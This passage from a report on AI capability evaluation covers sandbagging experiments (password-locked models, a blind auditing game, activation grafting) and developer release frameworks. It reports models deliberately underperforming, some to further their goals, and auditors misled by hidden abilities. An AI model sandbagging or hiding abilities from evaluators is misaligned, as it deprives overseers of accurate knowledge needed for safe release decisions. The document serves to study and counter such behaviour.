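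Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, call worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open release. They also say that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and published the weights only after safety evaluations. When describing that release, they don't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model for those evaluations.

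## Models built to hide what they can do

Most of the estimates described so far assume that the model isn't *sandbagging*, which means performing below its real ability on an evaluation. Sandbagging makes the starting score too low and any gain from training hard to interpret. Researchers study the problem by building models that hide a known ability and then checking whether testers can find it.

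### How sandbagging distorts a measured gain

Suppose a model could answer 50% of the questions on a test but sandbags, deliberately getting some wrong, and scores 30%. Training it on the target text teaches it the answers to another 10%. If the training also stops the sandbagging, the score rises to 60%, and the text appears to have added 30 points instead of 10. If the model keeps missing the same questions on purpose, the score rises to 40%, which gives the right gain but understates the model's ability by 20 points. If the model also hides what it learned from the text, the score stays at 30% and the text appears to have taught it nothing.

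If the text adds $L$ points, and sandbagging takes away $h_0$ points before training and $h_1$ points after it, then

$$\text{measured gain} = L + h_0 - h_1.$$

Testers see only the model's total score. Hiding can only lower the final score, so that score is still a lower bound on the capability the model could acquire. But the gain in score could be larger or smaller than what the model learned from the text.

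*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from refusal and ordinary failure. Testers can see a refusal, as they did when gpt-oss scored zero on the long biology questions, but a deliberate wrong answer looks like ignorance. A developer might train a model to underperform in front of auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. A model might also underperform because it infers that a high score would bring restrictions. Unlearning can accidentally have a similar effect when it leaves knowledge in the weights.

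### Password-locked models

Most later work builds on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models from 2024. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless it was given the password, and the researchers tried to restore its performance without the password. They could measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

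Greenblatt and colleagues tested coding, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice exam questions. When the task called for a long answer, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

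Poor demonstrations limited how well the locked models did, no matter how many were used. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. Good demonstrations could also fall short if the model couldn't imitate them well. On the code-explanation task, reference answers never brought the model up to the score it got with the password, but answers from the same model before locking came very close.

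This is a problem when the best demonstrations evaluators have are a weaker model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 used demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens the conclusion that Claude 3 lacked the abilities being tested. The problem would be worse if a model's hidden ability exceeded that of anyone who could write a demonstration.

Without good demonstrations, testers can still use reinforcement learning if they can tell right answers from wrong ones. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model attempted 640 problems in each round and then trained on the best 64 attempts. A model that gets 1% of problems right produces about six correct solutions per round, but one that gets 0.01% right has a 94% chance of producing none. The method recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the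 locked model got very few answers right at the start.

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out an ability in models built to resist such training. Supervised training on harmless worked examples quickly recovered the ability.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), including steering a model's internal activity. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code. Steering failed on both, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

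### The auditing game

The researchers in those studies knew which models were hiding something. An outside evaluator has to work that out without mistaking a weak model for one that is hiding its abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) reports a blind test of this harder problem, run by AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five harmless quirks as distractions. Sandbagging had to lower a model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what. They had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. The table shows how likely the second team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

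| Model | What it did | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |

The testers got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% to win. Even so, the testers first concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit to deploy.

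The testers wrongly concluded that Yew was sandbagging because it did worse than they expected from a model of its apparent size. Yew was a copy of a small Llama model, padded with layers that did nothing, and the testers already had the original as an example of an honest model.

In the first phase, the testers relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Some prompts raised scores, but they often helped honest models as much as sandbaggers, even when the prompt text had nothing to do with the task. Classifiers run on the models' internal activity pointed to deception in Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on other models, and the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

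Training worked much better. For each task they tried, the testers repeatedly trained the sandbagging model on one correct solution from a stronger model. This restored Cedar's performance to at least its level with the password. The testers ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking, but when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, training on one hacking solution raised Oak's score by about 35 points, which restored its performance fully.

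Training a model on a different task did not reliably reveal hidden hacking ability. Training Cedar on a single science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged on many tasks and the training undid much of this at once. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, so training it on reasoning and coding examples left its hacking score unchanged. The testers took the unchanged score as a sign that Oak was honest, and changed their correct verdict to a wrong one.

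Greenblatt and colleagues had found better transfer between subjects, but mainly when the model was locked on both. Training on a subject that wasn't locked didn't help much in their experiments either. To rule out selective sandbagging on a dangerous task, an evaluator therefore needs a correct demonstration of that task, which may be hard to write and risky to share.

Training the models not to refuse cut refusals almost to zero, but scores on most tests fell. Earlier studies had restored hidden ability this way, often with training data closer to the test. A developer that only removes refusals before testing, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, can't assume it has also removed sandbagging.

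### Why a gain is not proof of hiding

Honest models also improved after seeing one demonstration. Baobab gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the testers still suspected it of hiding ability. The small Llama model used as the honest reference gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. Some of these gains may be luck, because the testers kept whichever version of each model scored best on the evaluation.

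The largest honest gains came in tic-tac-toe, where most models reached nearly 100%. The computer opponent always made the same moves, so a model could learn to win every game by copying the one in the demonstration, without gaining any general skill at tic-tac-toe.

Other gains can't come from that sort of learning. When the testers trained the small Llama model on a coding solution instead of a reasoning problem, it improved on the reasoning problems by the same 10 points. The solution didn't contain the answers to those problems, so it probably got the model to use an ability it already had, perhaps by making it work more carefully or follow the expected format. The model had been performing below its best, though it wasn't hiding anything.

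Oak shows how these effects can mix. Its password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by about 35. If testers had attributed the whole 35-point gain to sandbagging, they would have overestimated the hidden part by a factor of nearly three. The other 22 points may include skill that Oak learned from the demonstration, such as how to use the tools, and ability that neither the password nor ordinary prompting brought out, but the experiment can't separate the two.

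An estimate of acquirable capability includes all 35 points, whatever their cause. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the task itself to remove possible sandbagging, because removing it is currently easier than detecting it.

The cause matters to anyone estimating what a text adds. Training in two stages partly solves this problem. In the example at the start of this section, the engineer could first train the model on a few demonstrations that contain nothing from the target text, and then on the text itself. If the score rises from 30% to 50% after the demonstrations and to 60% after the text, the text probably added about 10 points, not 30.

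The two-stage estimate will still be too high if some sandbagging survives the demonstrations and ends only during the later training, and too low if the demonstrations teach the model something that the text would have taught it. A small excess description length would suggest that training elicited an existing ability, but it wouldn't show whether the model had been hiding that ability or just using it badly.

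### Grafting an honest value into the model

A method from August 2026 avoids part of this problem because it brings out hidden ability without training. Le and colleagues record a model's internal activity on a few dozen questions when it is answering honestly and when it is sandbagging. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction. They then set the activity along that direction to its honest value and leave everything else unchanged:

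$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v.$$

Here $h$ is the layer's original activity, $v$ is the unit-length direction, and $t$ is the average position along it when the model is honest. In one small Qwen model, the position was about −28 when the model was sandbagging and 68 when it was honest. Grafting replaces the −28 with 68. An algorithm chooses five layers to graft by checking how closely the model's answers after grafting match its honest ones.

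Le and colleagues think earlier steering failed because it didn't move the activity far enough. In the same Qwen model, accuracy stayed low until the position reached around 31, about 61% of the way to the honest value, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero moves it only 29% of the way.

Grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning did about as well, while random directions recovered almost nothing. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction in the two models where Le and colleagues tested this. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that changing only one layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs.

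Grafting inserts the same values for every question and doesn't change the weights, so it can't give the model the answers. Any improvement must come from ability the model already had. If the method worked on a model under evaluation, testers could use it to find the model's true starting score, then train the model on the target text and measure the further gain.

The main obstacle is finding the honest value. Le and colleagues got it by using the password, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Recordings from harmless school science questions also worked for the questions in WMDP, so the honest examples needn't come from the dangerous subject, but testers still have to get the model to answer some questions honestly. A reference built without the password recovered only about 28% of the gap on dangerous topics.

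The examples must also involve the same kind of sandbagging as the model being tested. A direction taken from a model instructed to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing when the sandbagging came from fine-tuning. An evaluator therefore can't get a direction by telling a model to underperform and then use it to uncover sandbagging that has another cause.

The eleven models were also easy to suspect. In ten of them, the gap was at least 80 points, so the sandbagging score can't have been above 20%, less than guessing would give. A model that does much worse than guessing must be recognising many of the right answers and avoiding them. Sandbagging that looks like ordinary ignorance might have a different structure inside the model.

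Results on other tasks and models were less consistent. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three models specialised in code, but only 39% in a general model, where it also damaged normal coding. It didn't work reliably on models with circuit breaking. On one of these, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at the chosen answer, but much of the model's text was incoherent. Recovery was 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

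### How far planted hiding resembles the real thing

Planted sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by itself. One team trained Cedar and Oak specifically to fool another team, and neither model had to reason about when to underperform. A model that decided this for itself might have to reason about it, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging much easier to catch in a practice game with simpler models.

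Abilities hidden by a password lock are probably easier to elicit than abilities a model has come to hide without being trained to. A password lock is a simple rule, and the model has recently practised the ability it hides. Hiding that arises by itself could depend on the situation in more complicated ways, and the model might respond to attempts to remove it. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both warn that their success with fine-tuning may not carry over to this kind of hiding.

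One worry is that a lock added by fine-tuning is shallow, so more fine-tuning easily removes it. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, on a toy task with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked later, but it worked. This is reassuring evidence that fine-tuning can remove deeper locks too, though we can't tell from models this small what a large one might do.

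Le and colleagues came a little closer to natural sandbagging. They used rewards instead of example answers to train models to underperform when a question looked like part of an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three model families. But when they trained a model this way to write out its answers freely, grafting failed in three of four runs. The researchers chose and rewarded the behaviour in every case, so nobody yet knows whether grafting works on sandbagging that a model develops without such training.

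### Evidence from deployed models

Current models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), instructions to underperform lowered the model's score on the WMDP benchmark from 84.8% to 68.9%. The test doesn't show that the model sandbags without instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if the model tried it.

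Some models have underperformed in specially designed tests without being told to. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page listing the evaluator's findings on each model, reports strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, by an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sandbagged when doing so furthered their goals. Apollo Research found low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4. These tests often give a model a reason to underperform, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often models sandbag in ordinary evaluations.

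Evidence from outside such tests is thinner. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no sign of models sandbagging spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no instances of sandbagging. But *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy institute IAPS, says there is growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. It cites Apollo Research's work, so part of the disagreement may be over whether behaviour in a designed test counts.

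The negative findings are only weak evidence that the models were not sandbagging, because testers are poor at recognising it. Models also often notice that they are in a test. In Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned this in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo Research said that, given this awareness and the short testing period, it could conclude little about the model's alignment from low rates of misbehaviour. The same caution applies to low rates of sandbagging.

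Current models may sandbag spontaneously, but nobody has shown that this is a common cause of low scores. Ordinary underperformance is much better documented. Training a model on good demonstrations of the task before recording its starting score helps with both problems, so testers don't have to decide which one caused a low score.

Developers can also lower a model's measured ability on purpose, without the model hiding anything. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent requests that its filters classed as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's promise to tell users whenever this happened, but criticises the company because its launch announcement did not mention another set of safeguards, on the development of advanced language models. An outside tester who did not notice the switch to Opus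 4.8 would have recorded the wrong model's score.

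## What a claim of evaluation coverage can mean

Before releasing a model, a developer has to turn its test results into a statement about what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, states that none of the company's three new models "reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement". No set of tests can show, without added assumptions, that this holds however users prompt, equip or train the models, so readers need to know which tasks, texts, methods and budgets the testers tried.

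### The coverage grid

*Coverage* is the range of tasks, texts, methods and budgets for which an evaluation supports a claim. Each combination of one task, one body of text, one learning method and one budget is a cell in a grid, and running an experiment puts a score in one cell. The grid can include only methods that someone has already thought of. Four tasks, three bodies of text, five methods and four budgets make 240 cells, so twelve experiments fill 5% of them.

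"The model cannot do X" is a claim about every cell for task X, including untested ones. "After budget B on text D by method A, the model scored at most S" describes only particular runs, so no later result can make it false. Another team might still get a higher score using the same method with a better learning rate. But readers can see from such a record what the testers left out. For example, if the testers only varied the prompt, anyone deciding whether to release the weights knows that the fine-tuning cells are still empty.

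### Which cells follow from others

In the earlier invented example, a model scored 30% at first and 60% after an engineer spent $1,000 training it on 500 papers. Suppose the engineer also reached 50% with half of the papers, again for $1,000, and that a $10,000 run on all 500 reached only 52% because it trained for too long. Suppose everyone also accepts that nobody with $1,000 and all 500 papers could score above 70%. If we ignore sampling error, the highest reachable score must then lie in these ranges.

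| Text | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 of the papers | 30–70% | 50–70% | 50–100% |
| All 500 papers | 30–70% | 60–70% | 60–100% |

A lower limit also applies to cells with more money or more text. Someone with $10,000 could repeat the $1,000 run, which scored 60%, so the lower limit at $10,000 is 60% even though the $10,000 run scored 52%. An upper limit also applies to cells with less money or less text, because anything a person can do with $100 they can also do with $1,000.

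Without the 70% premise, all six ranges would extend to 100%. The 60% score at $1,000 doesn't rule out a higher score at $100. If a better recipe reached 65% for $100, the lower limit in the $1,000 cell would also rise to 65%.

These rules apply to the best procedure within a budget, but a particular method can do worse with more resources. Longer fine-tuning halved the share of forgotten book titles that Hu, Fu and colleagues' model recalled. Adding a grammar book made GPT-4 Turbo worse at translating into Kalamang. A team that tests only its largest budget may therefore set its lower bound too low.

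The result in one cell often gives no information about another. A score after fine-tuning doesn't set a lower limit on what someone could achieve with prompts alone. Success on one task usually doesn't imply success on another either, since a model that does well on multiple-choice questions may still be poor at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The exception is when one task is a necessary step in another, because the highest success rate for the whole task can't exceed the highest rate for that step. Evaluators rely on this when they use a harmless proxy to conclude that a model can't complete a dangerous project. The argument requires an upper limit on the success rate for the step, and it fails if the project can be completed without that step.

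Developers also extend findings from one model to the next. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that the company fine-tunes from one below its High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. The reasoning behind the table shows when an upper limit carries over. If the developer made $M'$ by training $M$ on text $T_0$ with budget $B_0$, then

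$$A(M', T, B) \le A(M,\; T \cup T_0,\; B + B_0).$$

Anyone with the developer's and the attacker's combined budgets and texts could start from $M$, repeat the developer's further training, and then add the attacker's. So an upper limit on $M$ for attackers with $1 million does not cover a successor on which the developer spent another $50 million.

### What developers and regulators require

OpenAI's 2025 framework is more specific about how to elicit capabilities than the other two large developers' policies. The company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and matches the test to the access that attackers would have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to use "a conservative upper bound"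 on the model's performance without sandbagging, which assumes that such a bound is available.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, treats one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". It also states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Both statements can be true only with an added premise, such as that no likely misuser will outperform the testers at elicitation by more than a certain margin.

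These rules may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers seek to give a model "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with it. Scaffolding means the software around a model. Google doesn't name fine-tuning in that passage, although "other augmentations" could include it. Google acknowledges that outsiders may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk", and responds by making its evaluations conservative. The acknowledgement undermines Barnett and Thiergart's premise that evaluators can get more out of a model than misusers can.

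Anthropic has moved from specific rules to general ones. Its early policy called for using 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a dangerous level. In October 2024, the company replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because it said specific methods can become outdated. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July specifies no elicitation method and no test of a fine-tuned model. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence in regular Risk Reports.

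General rules adapt better to new methods, but they make failures harder to spot. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists shortfalls it found in 2024 by checking its work against the old rules. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low. An outsider would find it much harder to show that the company had fallen short of a general standard like "significant effort".

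Under METR's guidelines on capability elicitation, evaluators read through failed attempts and separate spurious failures, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, from failures that reflect a real limit in the model's ability. A low score is stronger evidence of such a limit if few of the failures were spurious.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most capable models of companies that sign it. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could do, and the code lists fine-tuning among the possible techniques. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may instead show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on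 2 August 2026.

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators. According to the online article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark scores. Such scores can mislead if testers only prompted the models, because an unlearned model and a filtered model can have the same low score before fine-tuning but very different scores afterward. Comparing the models after fine-tuning would be much better evidence that they were similarly safe.

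### How claims age

A lower bound stays valid as long as people can get the model, text and tools used in the successful run. An upper bound can fail at any time because the available text and the set of known methods keep growing. Somebody may publish a clearer tutorial, find a better way to turn papers into study material, or connect the model to a new search tool. Cheaper chips can also invalidate an upper bound, since $1,000 then buys a longer training run.

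In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of such improvements. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as tool use, better prompts and choosing among several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised the benchmark score by the same amount. Most techniques gave the same gain as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

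Those estimates are for models that are now several generations old. Newer results on learning from documents are measured in test points rather than compute, and they vary widely. Better prompting added 5.5 points on CL-bench, while a better training recipe added 50 points on questions about Wikipedia pages. Because these gains are so uneven, their average would be a poor guide to how long a particular claim will hold.

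Early frameworks set fixed intervals for repeat testing. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic also began with a three-month interval, but found that teams were prioritizing frequent tests over thorough ones. In October 2024, it switched to testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

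Under current rules, reassessment depends mainly on changes in the model. Google reassesses a new version if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed" or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

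Suppose somebody publishes a recipe that lets any engineer raise a two-year-old model's score from 60% to 75% for $1,000. The model's weights and exhibited capability haven't changed, but its known acquirable capability is 15 points higher. It is unclear under OpenAI's rule whether that counts as a material change. Other commitments partly address this case. OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", and Google may test more often if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

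Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly deployed models, including those that haven't changed. It can reconsider old claims each time, but its policy doesn't explicitly require it to rerun the tests. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU code also requires developers to consider forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and new architectures. These forecasts can suggest that a claim will soon be out of date, but developers still have to run a new experiment to get a missing result.

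### Open weights and hosted models

A claim about an open model has to cover far more cells than a claim about a hosted one. Once the weights are public, anyone who can pay for a method can use it, and users can switch off any filter that came with the model. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. The claim has to cover fine-tuning, outside search tools and combinations of the two, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

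A company that hosts its model can prevent users from reaching some cells. If it doesn't offer fine-tuning, outsiders can't train the model unless they steal the weights. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can inspect the training data, although Casper and colleagues cite several studies that used such services to tamper with closed models. It can also limit what the model's own search tool returns, but a user can still find a paper elsewhere and paste it into the prompt.

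An upper limit for an open model would also cover a hosted copy with the same tools, since people with the weights can do everything the host's customers can. The reverse doesn't hold, which is why OpenAI's 2025 framework lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment.

Hosting also lets a developer correct its mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

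A developer can use this difference by opening access in stages. Gilbert + Tobin say companies must consider measures under the EU code such as offering a model over the internet to registered users first, then widening access only after monitoring has gone well. Monitoring can reveal prompts and tools that the testers missed, but not what will happen when people fine-tune the model, so the developer has to test that before releasing the weights.

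### Whether to fine-tune every model before release

Prompting alone can leave a lot of capability hidden, as it did with gpt-oss in biology and with the sandbagging model Oak in hacking. A developer that tests a model without fine-tuning it first could miss large gains that outsiders would find later.

Elicitation can take little compute. If O'Brien and colleagues had spent 1% of their pretraining compute on it, as under Anthropic's early rule, they could have done four of their fine-tuning runs. A worst-case run with reinforcement learning on a much larger model would take far more compute.

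Skilled staff and time may be harder to find than chips. Somebody has to write expert-level tasks, collect good demonstrations and work out whether a low score reflects the model or a badly chosen learning rate. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. OpenAI cites its faster pace of releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies. A developer that had to fine-tune every minor update might rush the work, and a rushed run can produce a low score that looks reassuring.

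The case for fine-tuning tests is weaker for a hosted model that nobody outside the company can train, but the weights could still be stolen, and fine-tuning can uncover sandbagging that prompting misses. A sensible compromise is to run full fine-tuning tests before any release of weights and once for each newly pretrained model, then use lighter tests on updates. By the inequality above, an earlier upper limit covers an update only if it allowed for the developer's extra training as well as the attacker's. Otherwise the developer has to rely on the lighter tests to show that little has changed.

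### How large a safety margin should be

A safety margin is the gap between the test result at which a developer acts and the result it considers dangerous. If 80% on some test would be dangerous and the margin is ten points, the developer adds safeguards at 70%. The margin has to allow for capabilities that the testers failed to elicit and for improvements that outsiders make before the next test, so a developer with no margin is assuming that nobody will get a higher score than its own best.

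It is hard to choose the size of the buffer. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, one good technique could use up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's early policy. Two techniques that each gave a fivefold gain would together give a twenty-five-fold gain if their effects multiplied, about four times the buffer. In 2024 Anthropic found that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer. When it dropped the figure, it said the science was not "mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Expressing a buffer in compute also requires a reliable trend between compute and test scores, which Lourie and colleagues' work suggests is often missing.

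Too wide a margin also does harm. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under a rule like that, a wide margin could stop work on a harmless model, so a developer has a motive to choose a narrow one.

Google builds its margin into "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. That makes sense if, for example, the model got its score through a shortcut in the test, but a margin protects less if the developer can shrink it after a model has crossed the threshold.

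The EU code requires an appropriate margin without giving a size. The margin must allow for uncertainties that include under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments, and these suggest a less arbitrary way to set it. For each past assessment, a developer could record how many points outsiders later added to the best score on the same test with the same budget. If the differences in ten cases were 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 30 points, a margin of 12 points would have been enough in nine of them. The record would be useful only if outsiders had tried hard to beat the scores. It would also be little help in predicting a rare large jump, like the one in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score.

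When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes treats the model as having crossed it, rather than using a numerical margin to account for the uncertainty. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluations had led the company to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the warning by more than three weeks.

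Taken literally, though, this rule would apply to every model, because tests alone never rule anything out. Developers have to judge which assumptions are plausible enough to rely on. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.
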